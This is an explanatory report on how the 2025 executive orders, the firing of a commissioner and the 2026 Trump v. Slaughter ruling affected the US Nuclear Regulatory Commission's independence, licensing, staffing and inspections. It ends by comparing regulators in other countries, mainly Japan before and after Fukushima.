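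## The 2025 executive orders, the firing of a commissioner and the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

The NRC changed its hearing rules because President Trump told it to. Earlier presidents had influenced the agency mainly by choosing its members and chairman and by proposing its budget. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Trump also claimed control over its rules and its reading of the law, and the power to fire its commissioners. The Supreme Court did not endorse his claim to the firing power until the end of this period, in a case about a different agency.

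When President Trump took office in January 2025, he first replaced the commission's chairman, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, with David Wright, a Republican commissioner. Congress had always allowed presidents to do this. Hanson stayed on as an ordinary commissioner, with a term that ran to the end of June 2029.

### Control over rules and legal positions

Since 1981, presidents have required ordinary departments to send their most economically important rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, before issuing them. On February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended this review to many independent agencies, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The NRC's commissioners can still vote for a major safety rule, but the president's staff now review it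 before the agency can publish it.

Trump also declared that he and the Attorney General would interpret the law for the whole executive branch. Its employees may not present a different interpretation as the official one without permission. Much of the NRC's power depends on vague phrases such as "adequate protection" of the public, so whoever interprets them helps decide what the agency can require. A judge can still reject the president's interpretation, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

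The order also told the budget office to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and check whether the agencies' spending matched the president's priorities. Trump did this without firing anyone at the NRC or asking Congress for a new law. But in February 2025 the statute still appeared to protect a commissioner who refused to cooperate.

### The order to remake the commission

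Executive Order 14300, of May 23, 2025, concerns the NRC alone. In it, Trump blamed the shortage of new reactors on a "fundamental error". He said the agency was too cautious and was not "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress had taken the job of promoting nuclear energy away from the regulator in 1974.

Trump wanted the country's nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so companies would have to open roughly 12 a year for 25 years. In the busiest period, from 1973 to 1987, they opened about six a year. Trump told the NRC to use this target and his other nuclear policies as a guide when rewriting its regulations.

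Trump gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor could keep running. The time is counted from the first required step and pauses only if the applicant fails to do its part. The staff's schedule for NuScale's first design review was 42 months, though the second review took less than two years. The NRC could in principle meet a deadline by rejecting an application, but Trump also required that a "reasonably diligent applicant" be able to get through the process successfully in the time allowed, which makes rejection harder to justify.

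The order called for staff cuts as part of a reorganization, although some offices, including the one that licenses new reactors, could grow. The NRC had to plan the reorganization with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. It also had to shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the minimum the law allows. The committee was to focus on licensing issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy".

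A team of at least 20 officials would draft replacements for the NRC's regulations and guidance, and the agency would work on them with the DOGE team and the president's budget office. Trump wanted proposals within nine months and final rules within 18 months. Besides changing its rules on radiation and hearings, the NRC had to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its system for inspecting and rating plants, and strictly limit when it could require design changes after construction had begun.

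The NRC also had to create a fast route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested. For these designs, the agency would examine only the risks from new uses of the reactor and accept the department's work on the rest. Departments that want the reactors built would therefore make part of the safety judgement, an arrangement close to the one Congress ended in 1974.

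### What Congress had already asked for

Trump presented the order partly as carrying out existing laws, above all the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Those laws provide a much better basis for some of his commands than for others.

| Command | Law Trump cited | What he added |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the benefits of nuclear power | The ADVANCE Act, which tells the NRC to be efficient and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily | "Facilitating nuclear power" as part of the mission, and economic and national security as things to consider |
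| Meet licensing deadlines | The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, under which the NRC had adopted nonbinding schedules | Fixed limits of 18 months and one year, enforced by caps on fees |
| Revise environmental reviews | Congress's 2023 changes to environmental law | His own energy policies as a further guide |
| Reorganize and cut staff | The ADVANCE Act's general aim | The cuts themselves and the role of the DOGE team |
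| Reconsider the radiation model and ALARA | None | The whole command |
| Shrink the advisory committee | None, beyond keeping to its legal duties | The whole command |

The first row matters most. Suppose a test of a safety valve would slightly reduce the risk of an accident but delay a plant by six months. Under the ADVANCE Act, the NRC has to ask whether the test is necessary. Trump told it to also consider how the delay would harm the economy and national security. Someone could defend this as a fair reading of the Act's word "unnecessarily", since a precaution's harms can outweigh its benefits. But Congress did not tell the agency to facilitate nuclear power. The staff cuts have even less support in the Act, which gave the NRC more freedom to hire specialists.

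Trump added that officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the NRC must still offer the hearings and make the safety findings that the law requires. However, the February order weakens the clause's protection by letting the president and the Attorney General decide what the applicable law means. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the clause, but they may be able to challenge a rule or licence that results from the order.

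### The firing of Christopher Hanson

By then Trump was already firing members of other independent agencies. In March 2025 he dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On May 22, the day before he signed the NRC order, the Supreme Court let him keep Gwynne Wilcox off the National Labor Relations Board while her lawsuit continued. The justices thought the government would probably show that the board exercised "considerable executive power", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The NRC could also be said to exercise such power.

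On June 13, 2025, an email from the White House personnel office told Hanson that his position was "terminated effective immediately". He had four years left to serve. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause, contrary to the law and long-standing precedent. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said organizations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", and that the president could remove people who exercise his executive authority. She cited none of the causes for removal listed in the statute.

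House Democrats called the firing illegal. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports nuclear power, warned that arbitrarily removing commissioners would create uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear energy. Its objection is harder to dismiss as partisan than the Democrats', because many of its members would benefit from faster licensing.

The Congressional Research Service reported that members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their dismissals. Hanson appears not to have sued. If so, no court considered whether his removal was lawful. Slaughter's case suggests that he might have gained little by suing. A district judge ordered the government to reinstate her and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and then ruled against her 15 months after Trump fired her.

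### Down to three commissioners

Hanson's removal left four commissioners. Wright's term ended on June 30, before the Senate had confirmed him for another, so only three remained for most of July. The Senate confirmed him at the end of the month, but Annie Caputo, a Republican, announced her resignation at about the same time, saying she wanted to focus on her family.

| Period | Sitting commissioners | What changed |
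|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 5 | |
| Mid-June to June 30 | 4 | Trump fired Hanson |
| July | 3 | Wright's term ended |
| August to November | 3 | Wright returned and Caputo left |
| December | 4, then 5 | Ho Nieh joined, followed by Douglas Weaver around the end of the year |
| January 2026 | 5 | Trump made Nieh chairman |

The NRC needs three commissioners for a quorum, so for about five months one more departure would have stopped it from acting. A president who wanted reactors licensed quickly had little reason to want that. The Senate's timetable and Caputo's decision contributed as much to the shortage of commissioners as the firing did.

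Two of the three commissioners that autumn, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, were Democrats appointed by President Biden. They could outvote Wright, but Trump had just fired one of their colleagues, and in September they told senators they thought he could fire them too. A dismissal can influence the remaining commissioners even if it does not immediately change the majority.

Hanson's removal also gave Trump control of the commission sooner. If Hanson had stayed, Trump would normally have had to wait until Crowell's term ended in June 2027 to fill a third seat. Instead, he had filled three by about the end of 2025.

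### The precedent that had protected commissioners

The legal protection that Trump ignored came from an earlier dispute over a fired trade commissioner. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC who opposed his policies. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

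In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. The justices said that the FTC exercised none of the president's executive power. They called its work "quasi-legislative" because it helped Congress by filling in the details of laws, and "quasi-judicial" because it helped the courts by examining cases. Congress could therefore protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. When Congress created the NRC four decades later, it used the same three causes for removal.

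A future Supreme Court justice later had an opportunity to question this precedent in a dispute about the NRC. After the Obama administration tried to abandon the Yucca Mountain waste site, Aiken County in South Carolina and others sued. The D.C. Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, dismissed the case because the NRC's commissioners had not yet decided whether the Department of Energy could withdraw its application.

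Judge Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result but wrote a separate opinion in *In Re Aiken County* to explore how the dispute had arisen "constitutionally speaking". The president could fire the Secretary of Energy at will, and so could direct the department, but could fire NRC commissioners only for cause. Two parts of the executive branch could therefore pursue opposite policies on the same waste site, and the president could direct only one of them.

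As a lower-court judge, Kavanaugh had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, which he called "an entrenched Supreme Court precedent" in words that a later court quoted, according to Go Syfert's *In Re Aiken Cnty*, a page on a case-law site. The law professor Jed Shugerman still took Kavanaugh's 2011 opinion as the strongest evidence of a "signal" that he would overrule the precedent if he could, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Kavanaugh joined the majority that overruled it in 2026, and the majority cited his 2011 opinion.

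However, Yucca Mountain was an imperfect example of a powerless president, because once Jaczko had stopped the safety evaluation, Obama had much of what he wanted without firing a commissioner.

### How the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Trump was entitled to fire Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so he needs officials to act for him. Roberts argued that if those officials could use the president's power against his wishes, the president could not take responsibility for what they did. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to fire them for any reason.

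The Constitution does not mention a presidential power to fire officials, so Roberts relied heavily on history. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. It deleted a clause that seemed to grant the president this power, because its opponents thought he already had it. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court accepted that view and struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to fire a postmaster. Roberts treated *Humphrey's Executor* as a mistake that later cases had reduced to almost nothing, and the majority overruled what remained.

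Under the majority's broad test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a command of Congress against private parties, though the majority did not fully define the term. Roberts pointed to the FTC's authority to write binding rules, judge violations in its own proceedings, and sue companies in federal court.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, put nuclear energy first in her list of matters that Congress and presidents had kept at a distance from partisan politics. She argued that the lawmakers of 1789 had debated whether the president could remove officials at all, but had not decided whether Congress could limit that power. Congress had also created dozens of agencies in the belief that the 1935 ruling protected them.

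She made a strong point about Alexander Hamilton, whom Roberts had quoted in favour of a single, responsible president. Hamilton also wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. If "displace" meant "dismiss", someone could support a single president without believing that the president must be free to fire any official. Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton had described removal as part of the executive power. The founding-era evidence is still less one-sided than the majority claimed, although the majority's reading is now the law.

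The majority said that the Federal Reserve might be different because it follows the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* to leave in place an order protecting Fed governor Lisa Cook from removal while her lawsuit continues, Ballotpedia reported.

### Whether the ruling covers the NRC

The Court struck down only the protection against removal for FTC commissioners. The NRC's clause lists the same causes for removal, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, thinks that similar provisions are now on "precarious legal footing". The Service did not name the NRC, but Justice Sotomayor listed it among the commissions that would now probably come under the president's control.

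The majority's test fits the NRC well. The agency writes binding rules, such as limits on radiation doses, and decides contested licensing cases itself. A fired commissioner could argue that the NRC differs from the FTC in relying largely on the Justice Department to file lawsuits. That argument would probably not be enough, because Roberts described writing rules and judging cases as executive powers in themselves. The NRC also lacks the Federal Reserve's historical defence, since the government began regulating nuclear energy only in the 1940s.

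Clark and colleagues reported two lawyers' views of what the ruling means for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets and is in a similar position to the NRC. Joel Eisen, a law professor, said that no legal doctrine now stops a president from removing its members. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School pointed out that the Court had not explicitly ended the members' protection, and that a president would still have to fire someone who then chose to sue. Both points apply to the NRC. The clause protecting its commissioners remains in the statute, but they would be unwise to rely on it.

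The commission's five seats, its limit on members from one party and its quorum should survive the loss of that clause because, as Roberts noted, the Court normally removes only the unconstitutional part of a law. Sotomayor replied that these provisions mean less when a president can fire members at will. A president with that power can end any fixed term early and can remove every member of the other party, as Trump did at the FTC.

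The quorum requirement would restrain a president somewhat more at the NRC. He could fire two dissenting commissioners and leave three to run the agency, but if he fired a third, the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

The ruling also leaves some doubt about whether the NRC's licensing judges can be protected from removal. The majority did not decide whether a president may directly remove lower-ranking officials whom an agency appoints, or whether Congress can protect judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court. Licensing judges only decide cases, which gives them a better argument for protection than the commissioners have. But they work inside an agency that also writes and enforces rules, and the commissioners can overturn their decisions. If the commissioners fear for their jobs, protecting the judges would give only limited help to residents who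 contest a licence.

Roberts argued that insulating an agency from the president often makes it more obedient to Congress. The NRC's experience supports him, since it cut back reactor inspections under pressure from a Senate subcommittee in 1998. But the ruling does not reduce Congress's control over the agency's budget. If commissioners resist a senator's demands, the agency may still lose money for inspections, and the president can now fire them for resisting him.

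Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about how much power the ruling gave the president. Congress had let independent agencies write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents could not control those agencies. This applies especially to the NRC, whose founding laws leave it to decide what counts as adequate protection. Congress would find it difficult to take any of that power back, because a president could veto the bill.

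Two days after the ruling, the NRC still proposed to keep the radiation risk model that Trump had criticized, but he had only ordered the agency to reconsider it. Commissioners would need much more courage to refuse a direct instruction to approve a particular reactor, because each would have to expect to be fired, as Hanson was.

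## What the commission has done since 2025

Since Trump's May 2025 order, the NRC has licensed reactors faster, lost more than a sixth of its staff, cut its inspections and begun rewriting most of its rules. Some of these changes affect only how soon a company gets an answer, but others reduce how much the agency knows about a plant, which could eventually change what it accepts as safe. There is no public evidence that Trump told the commissioners to approve a particular reactor.

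### Three construction permits

Between March and November 2026 the NRC issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects. The first went to TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, for a plant in Wyoming.

The second permit went to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The NRC began that review in July 2025 and finished it in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to its release *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). On November 9 the agency approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors that the developer X-energy and the chemical company Dow plan to build in Texas. "We delivered on the 18-month schedule," said the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, in the Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*.

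NRC staff had planned 42 months for NuScale's first design review, but that comparison overstates the new commission's speed, because a company can get a construction permit with only a preliminary safety analysis. X-energy has its permit but has not finished designing its reactor. The NRC still has to decide whether any of these plants may operate.

TVA also had a head start. The NRC had approved its site in 2019, the reactor resembles the larger ones TVA already runs, and a Canadian utility was working on the same design, as BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor* reports. X-energy and Dow had been talking with the agency since 2018.

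It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from Trump's order. NuScale's quick second review ended the month he signed the order. The 18-month review for the Texas permit apparently began in early May 2025, about two weeks before the order. X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, partly credited reforms Congress had made "over the last six years". But the Clinch River review, which finished ahead of schedule, took place entirely under the order.

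The NRC may not keep up this pace. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency was meeting its goals because it was "pretty much in a one-at-a-time framework" (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He expected trouble when several companies with different technologies applied at once. Schedules can also still slip, as when the NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027.

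### Fewer people to do the work

Crowell also told the senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as reported in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The agency had roughly 2,800 employees at the start of that period, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, so it lost about 18 percent of its staff and replaced about one in nine of those who left.

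ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, used the NRC's weekly reports to count 443 departures and 57 arrivals by mid-February 2026. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. Losses were especially heavy in the teams responsible for reactor and materials safety, and among people with at least ten years' experience.

Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the staff were changing how they review applications to focus on what matters most to safety, and that the agency was trying to hire about 80 people. Those hires would replace fewer than a fifth of those who left. In one sign of strain already, NRC lawyers withdrew from a licensing board hearing because of "limited resources", which the judge said had not happened in over 20 years.

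For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting the NRC's funding by 8.1 percent and its workforce by 196 posts. It also proposed a 24.2 percent cut for the Inspector General, whose office investigated the Davis-Besse delay and the closure of the Yucca Mountain review.

Nieh told senators that efficiencies under the ADVANCE Act of 2024 had removed the need for about 30 posts in licensing and 40 in oversight, along with some in support services that he gave no figure for. Those 70 posts are a little over a third of the proposed reduction. His explanation does not cover the Inspector General, who has more to examine while the agency changes its rules and loses experienced staff.

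### The inspection cuts

In March 2026 CNN reported an internal proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40 percent. According to Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency*, the largest cut, 56 percent, would be to emergency preparedness checks. Security inspections would fall by 48 percent, radiation protection by 38 percent and reactor safety by 30 percent.

The commissioners adopted most of the plan on March 25. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 percent, including steps the agency took in 2025 and security changes it had not yet approved. The two resident inspectors at each plant will stay and take over some of the work of visiting specialists.

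The agency argued that plants had become safer since 2000 and that many inspections found very little. Companies must still correct every violation. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "don't yield a lot of safety benefit".

Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a Democrat, approved most of the changes but warned against judging engineering inspections by how serious their findings are. Engineering inspectors look for equipment close to failing, so they mostly find problems that have not yet caused harm. Marzano (2026) wrote in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that recent inspections had uncovered poor maintenance, inadequate testing and weak management of ageing equipment. A pump with one of these faults may cause no trouble for years, until the plant needs it in an accident.

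The staff had proposed one 175-hour engineering inspection a year at each plant, replacing inspections that averaged 280 hours a year. At Nieh's request, the commissioners reduced this to one every three years, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis. That averages about 58 hours a year, 79 percent below the old average.

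Firing Christopher Hanson may have changed this safety decision. If he had stayed, Democrats would probably have held three of the five seats in March 2026, and Marzano wanted to keep the inspection annual. But nobody can know how Hanson would have voted, and the commissioners did not simply follow the chairman. The staff had also proposed ending a separate team inspection of how well companies find and fix their own problems, and the commissioners adopted Marzano's suggestion to keep a smaller version every three years.

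In early April the commission approved cutting security inspections by about half. The NRC currently stages mock attacks on plants to test their guards. By 2028 the plants' owners will run these drills while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An owner has some reason to choose an attack that its guards can defeat, so the drills will be useful only if the NRC examines the scenarios closely.

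The commissioners also changed what counts against a plant. Since January 2026, several "white" findings, which indicate low to moderate significance, no longer lead to a higher level of scrutiny. A white finding that the company itself identifies no longer affects the plant's standing, a change meant to encourage honest reporting. Inspectors will also record fewer violations of very low significance. A similar practice kept some clues to the corrosion at Davis-Besse out of inspection reports.

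In future the staff can change the inspection programme without a commission vote, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a change is a matter of policy. The staff may announce changes in notes to the commissioners' assistants, and the agency does not always publish these notes. This gives the chairman, who supervises the staff, more influence.

Congress and Trump both had a part in these cuts. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress told the NRC to report on how it could improve inspections. Trump then ordered it to revise the inspection programme and "reduce unnecessary burdens". Neither named a percentage, so the commissioners are responsible for the size of the cuts, including the decision to cut engineering inspections by more than their staff proposed.

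### Who examines the evidence

In October 2026 the NRC adopted a fast route for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department has already authorized and tested. A company can now cite the department's authorization as evidence that its design works, but it must explain how that evidence meets the NRC's requirements and account for any change in the design, the site or the hazards. For example, a developer that has run a test reactor in the Idaho desert could reuse its fuel tests when applying to build near a town in Ohio, but it would have to address the local flood risk and population separately.

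The final rule is more cautious than Trump's order, which had told the NRC to examine only the new risks. The NRC wrote in the rule that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review". It also added a subsection to reassure people who feared lower safety standards, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Reactor start-ups, including Valar Atomics, supported the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York were among the sceptics. Some objectors pointed out that military data might be classified, which would prevent outsiders from checking it.

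The rule's effect will depend on how thoroughly reviewers question the departments' work. Nieh told senators that the NRC would not "recreate" fuel tests from the Energy Department's pilot programme, but would check whether the results met its requirements. Repeating a well-run test would waste money. But he did not directly answer when senators asked how the agency would decide whether the data were valid.

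The NRC is also reducing the work of its outside experts. On November 17 it published a rule limiting the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires, focusing on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the committee would no longer automatically examine applications to extend a plant's licence or review the agency's safety research every three years. It would also lose its authority to recommend a new safety rule and receive an answer within 90 days. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission wanted to give the committee a stronger role in starting new rules.

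The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, called the change "reflective of our mission". The commissioners can still ask for other reviews, but they may not ask about a danger they have overlooked, and outside experts are useful partly because they can point out such dangers. The expected savings of less than $400,000 a year are a weak reason to give up that benefit. A better reason is to let the experts concentrate on new designs, since the NRC expects over two dozen applications from small and advanced reactor companies in the coming years.

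The broadest change, which is still a proposal, is a set of amendments that the NRC issued on July 1. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553 pages, which cover how companies choose sites for reactors and then license, build, modify, run and dismantle them. An official who works on reactor licensing told ProPublica that it was hard to know whether the agency was removing unnecessary steps or making the public less safe, because at such speed "everything just kind of gets lost in a mush."

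### The deadline for final rules

Trump had given the NRC until November 23, 2026, to finish its new rules. The table lists the main ones and how far each had got.

| Rule | Progress by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Caps on licensing fees | Final in June 2026 |
| Use of Energy and Defense Department reactor data | Final in October |
| Contested hearings | Final on November 3, for cases announced from December 3 |
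| Advisory committee | Published November 17, effective February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17 |
| Very small reactors | Proposed May 1; no sign of a final rule |
| Reactor licensing overhaul | Proposed July 1; no sign of a final rule |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July; no sign of a final rule |

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted more than two dozen rules that Trump's order required, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The October rule also amends Part 53, the framework for advanced reactors that Congress requested in 2019, so the NRC had evidently completed that framework by then.

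White House review caused some of the delay. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still at the White House the following February. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, complained that the administration was adding steps that slowed the agency while shortening the time for experts and the public to comment.

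### Reports of outside pressure

Many accounts of political pressure involve Seth Cohen, a lawyer who entered the government through DOGE and became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. At a 2025 meeting, he told department officials to assume that the commission would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed.

David Wright, Nieh's predecessor as chairman, told senators that Cohen had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" what the departments did. Wright said he had refused. A person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen had only wanted the agencies to review designs at the same time. Cohen now sits on a committee that steers the NRC's reforms, along with the agency's general counsel and executive director.

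Valar Atomics and two other companies sued to remove their reactors from the NRC's authority. ProPublica reported that lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, but that new Trump appointees pushed for a settlement and the NRC lawyer working on the case left. A settlement could determine whether the NRC reviews such reactors at all. Cohen had also handed out Valar hats at the NRC's offices, and ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules.

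Three NRC and Energy Department officials told Camacho that the commission made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. Two Energy Department officials said that DOGE's representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote. All five spoke anonymously, so their motives are hard to judge. Better evidence comes from the NRC itself, which told Camacho's news outlet that the president decides if the agency and the White House cannot agree on a significant rule.

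Nieh rejects the charge of interference. He told a House committee in April 2026 that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). A month later he promised senators "no rubber-stamping" and a rigorous review for every licence. The proposal to keep the radiation risk model that Trump had criticized gives his defence some support.

None of these reports identifies a reactor that the staff considered unsafe and the commissioners licensed anyway. But pressure could affect a decision long before the commissioners see it. An NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising a concern that the industry or the White House would dislike. If an engineer never writes a concern down, the commissioners cannot consider it, and neither can a licensing board or the Inspector General.

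### How a decline would first appear

American nuclear plants had no serious accident in the 18 months after Trump's order, but this is very weak evidence about how his changes affected safety. If each of the country's 94 reactors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one such accident in 18 months is about 0.7 percent. If the order had immediately made core damage ten times as likely at every reactor, the chance would still have been only about 7 percent.

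The changes have also had little time to affect safety. Morgan Lewis expected the new inspections to start only with the next inspection cycle. TVA does not expect its Clinch River reactor to enter commercial operation until December 2033, so a mistake in the commission's review of it could go unnoticed for a decade or more.

Less serious events would give an earlier warning. The NRC tracks emergency shutdowns and accident "precursors", events that could have damaged a reactor core if a few more things had gone wrong. It used both to argue that plants had become safe enough for fewer inspections, so a lasting rise in either would be a good reason to restore the inspections. The number of minor violations will no longer be much help in judging safety, because inspectors will record fewer even if plants are no better run. Researchers could instead track how often NRC inspectors find a significant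 fault that the company had missed.

In licensing, the best evidence would be the changes reviewers still require companies to make. NuScale had to redesign parts of its reactor after testing its emergency valves. If the next dozen applicants get through review on time with hardly any changes, their designs may be unusually good, or the staff may have stopped asking difficult questions. Published disagreements among the staff and commissioners would help outsiders tell which.

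The commissioners told the staff to assess the combined effects of the inspection cuts and other rule changes, and one assessment is due in December 2028. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) says the staff may restore inspections if they see "a significant decline in safety performance". Marzano worried that by then the agency might be reacting to problems it used to catch early.

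## What other countries' nuclear regulators show about independence

The NRC's recent changes are too new to judge by their effect on accidents, but other countries set up their regulators differently decades ago, and their experience might show whether independence makes plants safer. Independence can mean that a regulator is separate from the people who promote and run reactors, or that its leaders are protected from the politicians who appoint them, and a regulator can have the first without the second.

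### What the treaty requires

The main international rule on the independence of nuclear regulators is Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a treaty negotiated through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1994). It had 95 parties as of April 2024 (IAEA, 2024). Each party must give its regulator adequate authority, expertise, money and staff. It must also ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Congress made a similar separation in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

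The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not require fixed terms for a regulator's leaders or stop a head of government from dismissing them. It is more specific about radiation exposure, which Article 15 requires countries to keep "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC now proposes to drop that standard from nearly all its rules.

According to an article on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) website, Article 8 requires the regulator to be independent, with its legal status and decision-making powers clearly defined in national law. Yet Canada's government dismissed Linda Keen as president of the CNSC in January 2008. She had insisted that an ageing reactor at Chalk River stay shut until its owner connected two cooling pumps to emergency power. The reactor made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, and hospitals were running short. A few weeks before Keen's dismissal,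 Parliament passed a law to restart the reactor. A court upheld the dismissal because she served as president at the government's pleasure.

Enforcement of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is weak. Governments report on their own compliance and discuss one another's reports at confidential meetings at least every three years. Japan was a party throughout the decade before the Fukushima accident, even though its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

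### Japan before the tsunami

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated Japan's reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which wanted more nuclear power, and officials moved between the ministry's promotional and regulatory offices during their careers. A separate safety commission was supposed to check the agency's work but had little power over the companies.

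The Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), stood on the coast with its main reactor buildings about 10 metres above sea level. Its designers had planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and TEPCO raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. That same year, a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's northeast coast, including the part nearest Fukushima.

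In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that this could mean a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked an engineering society to study it further and did not build a higher sea wall in the meantime. In 2009 a seismologist told one of the regulator's expert panels that an earthquake in the year 869 had sent a tsunami far inland in the same region. The regulator deferred the matter. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011. Four days later, waves of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

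In 2012, an inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, which called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulators had also told companies they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked the companies to write the justification. The inquiry thought the accident might have been preventable if Japan had copied the emergency measures the NRC ordered after the September 11 attacks.

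The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced all this to Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. If culture was the cause, moving the regulator to another ministry would not help much. But the NRC also accepted a company's reassurances at Davis-Besse, in a very different culture. Kurokawa's other explanation, that the bureaucracy promoting nuclear power also regulated it, is easier to act on.

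Neither explanation accounts for the Onagawa plant, which had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the earthquake. A tsunami of about 13 metres reached it, but its reactors shut down safely, largely because its owner had chosen to build it nearly 15 metres above the sea. A cautious company can make up for a weak regulator, but nobody should count on a company being cautious.

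*Safety regulation* (2015), a book chapter comparing the American, French and Japanese systems, argues that the Fukushima disaster would probably have done less damage if Japan had separated its regulators more clearly from the power companies. The history of the tsunami estimates supports this. This is evidence for separating regulators from the industry and its promoters, but it has little bearing on whether a prime minister should be able to fire regulators.

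### The new regulator and the slow restarts

In September 2012 Japan replaced the old agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the Ministry of the Environment. The prime minister appoints the members for five-year terms with parliament's consent and may remove them only for reasons listed in the law. The law also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new commission required stronger defences against earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and existing reactors had to meet the new rules before they could restart.

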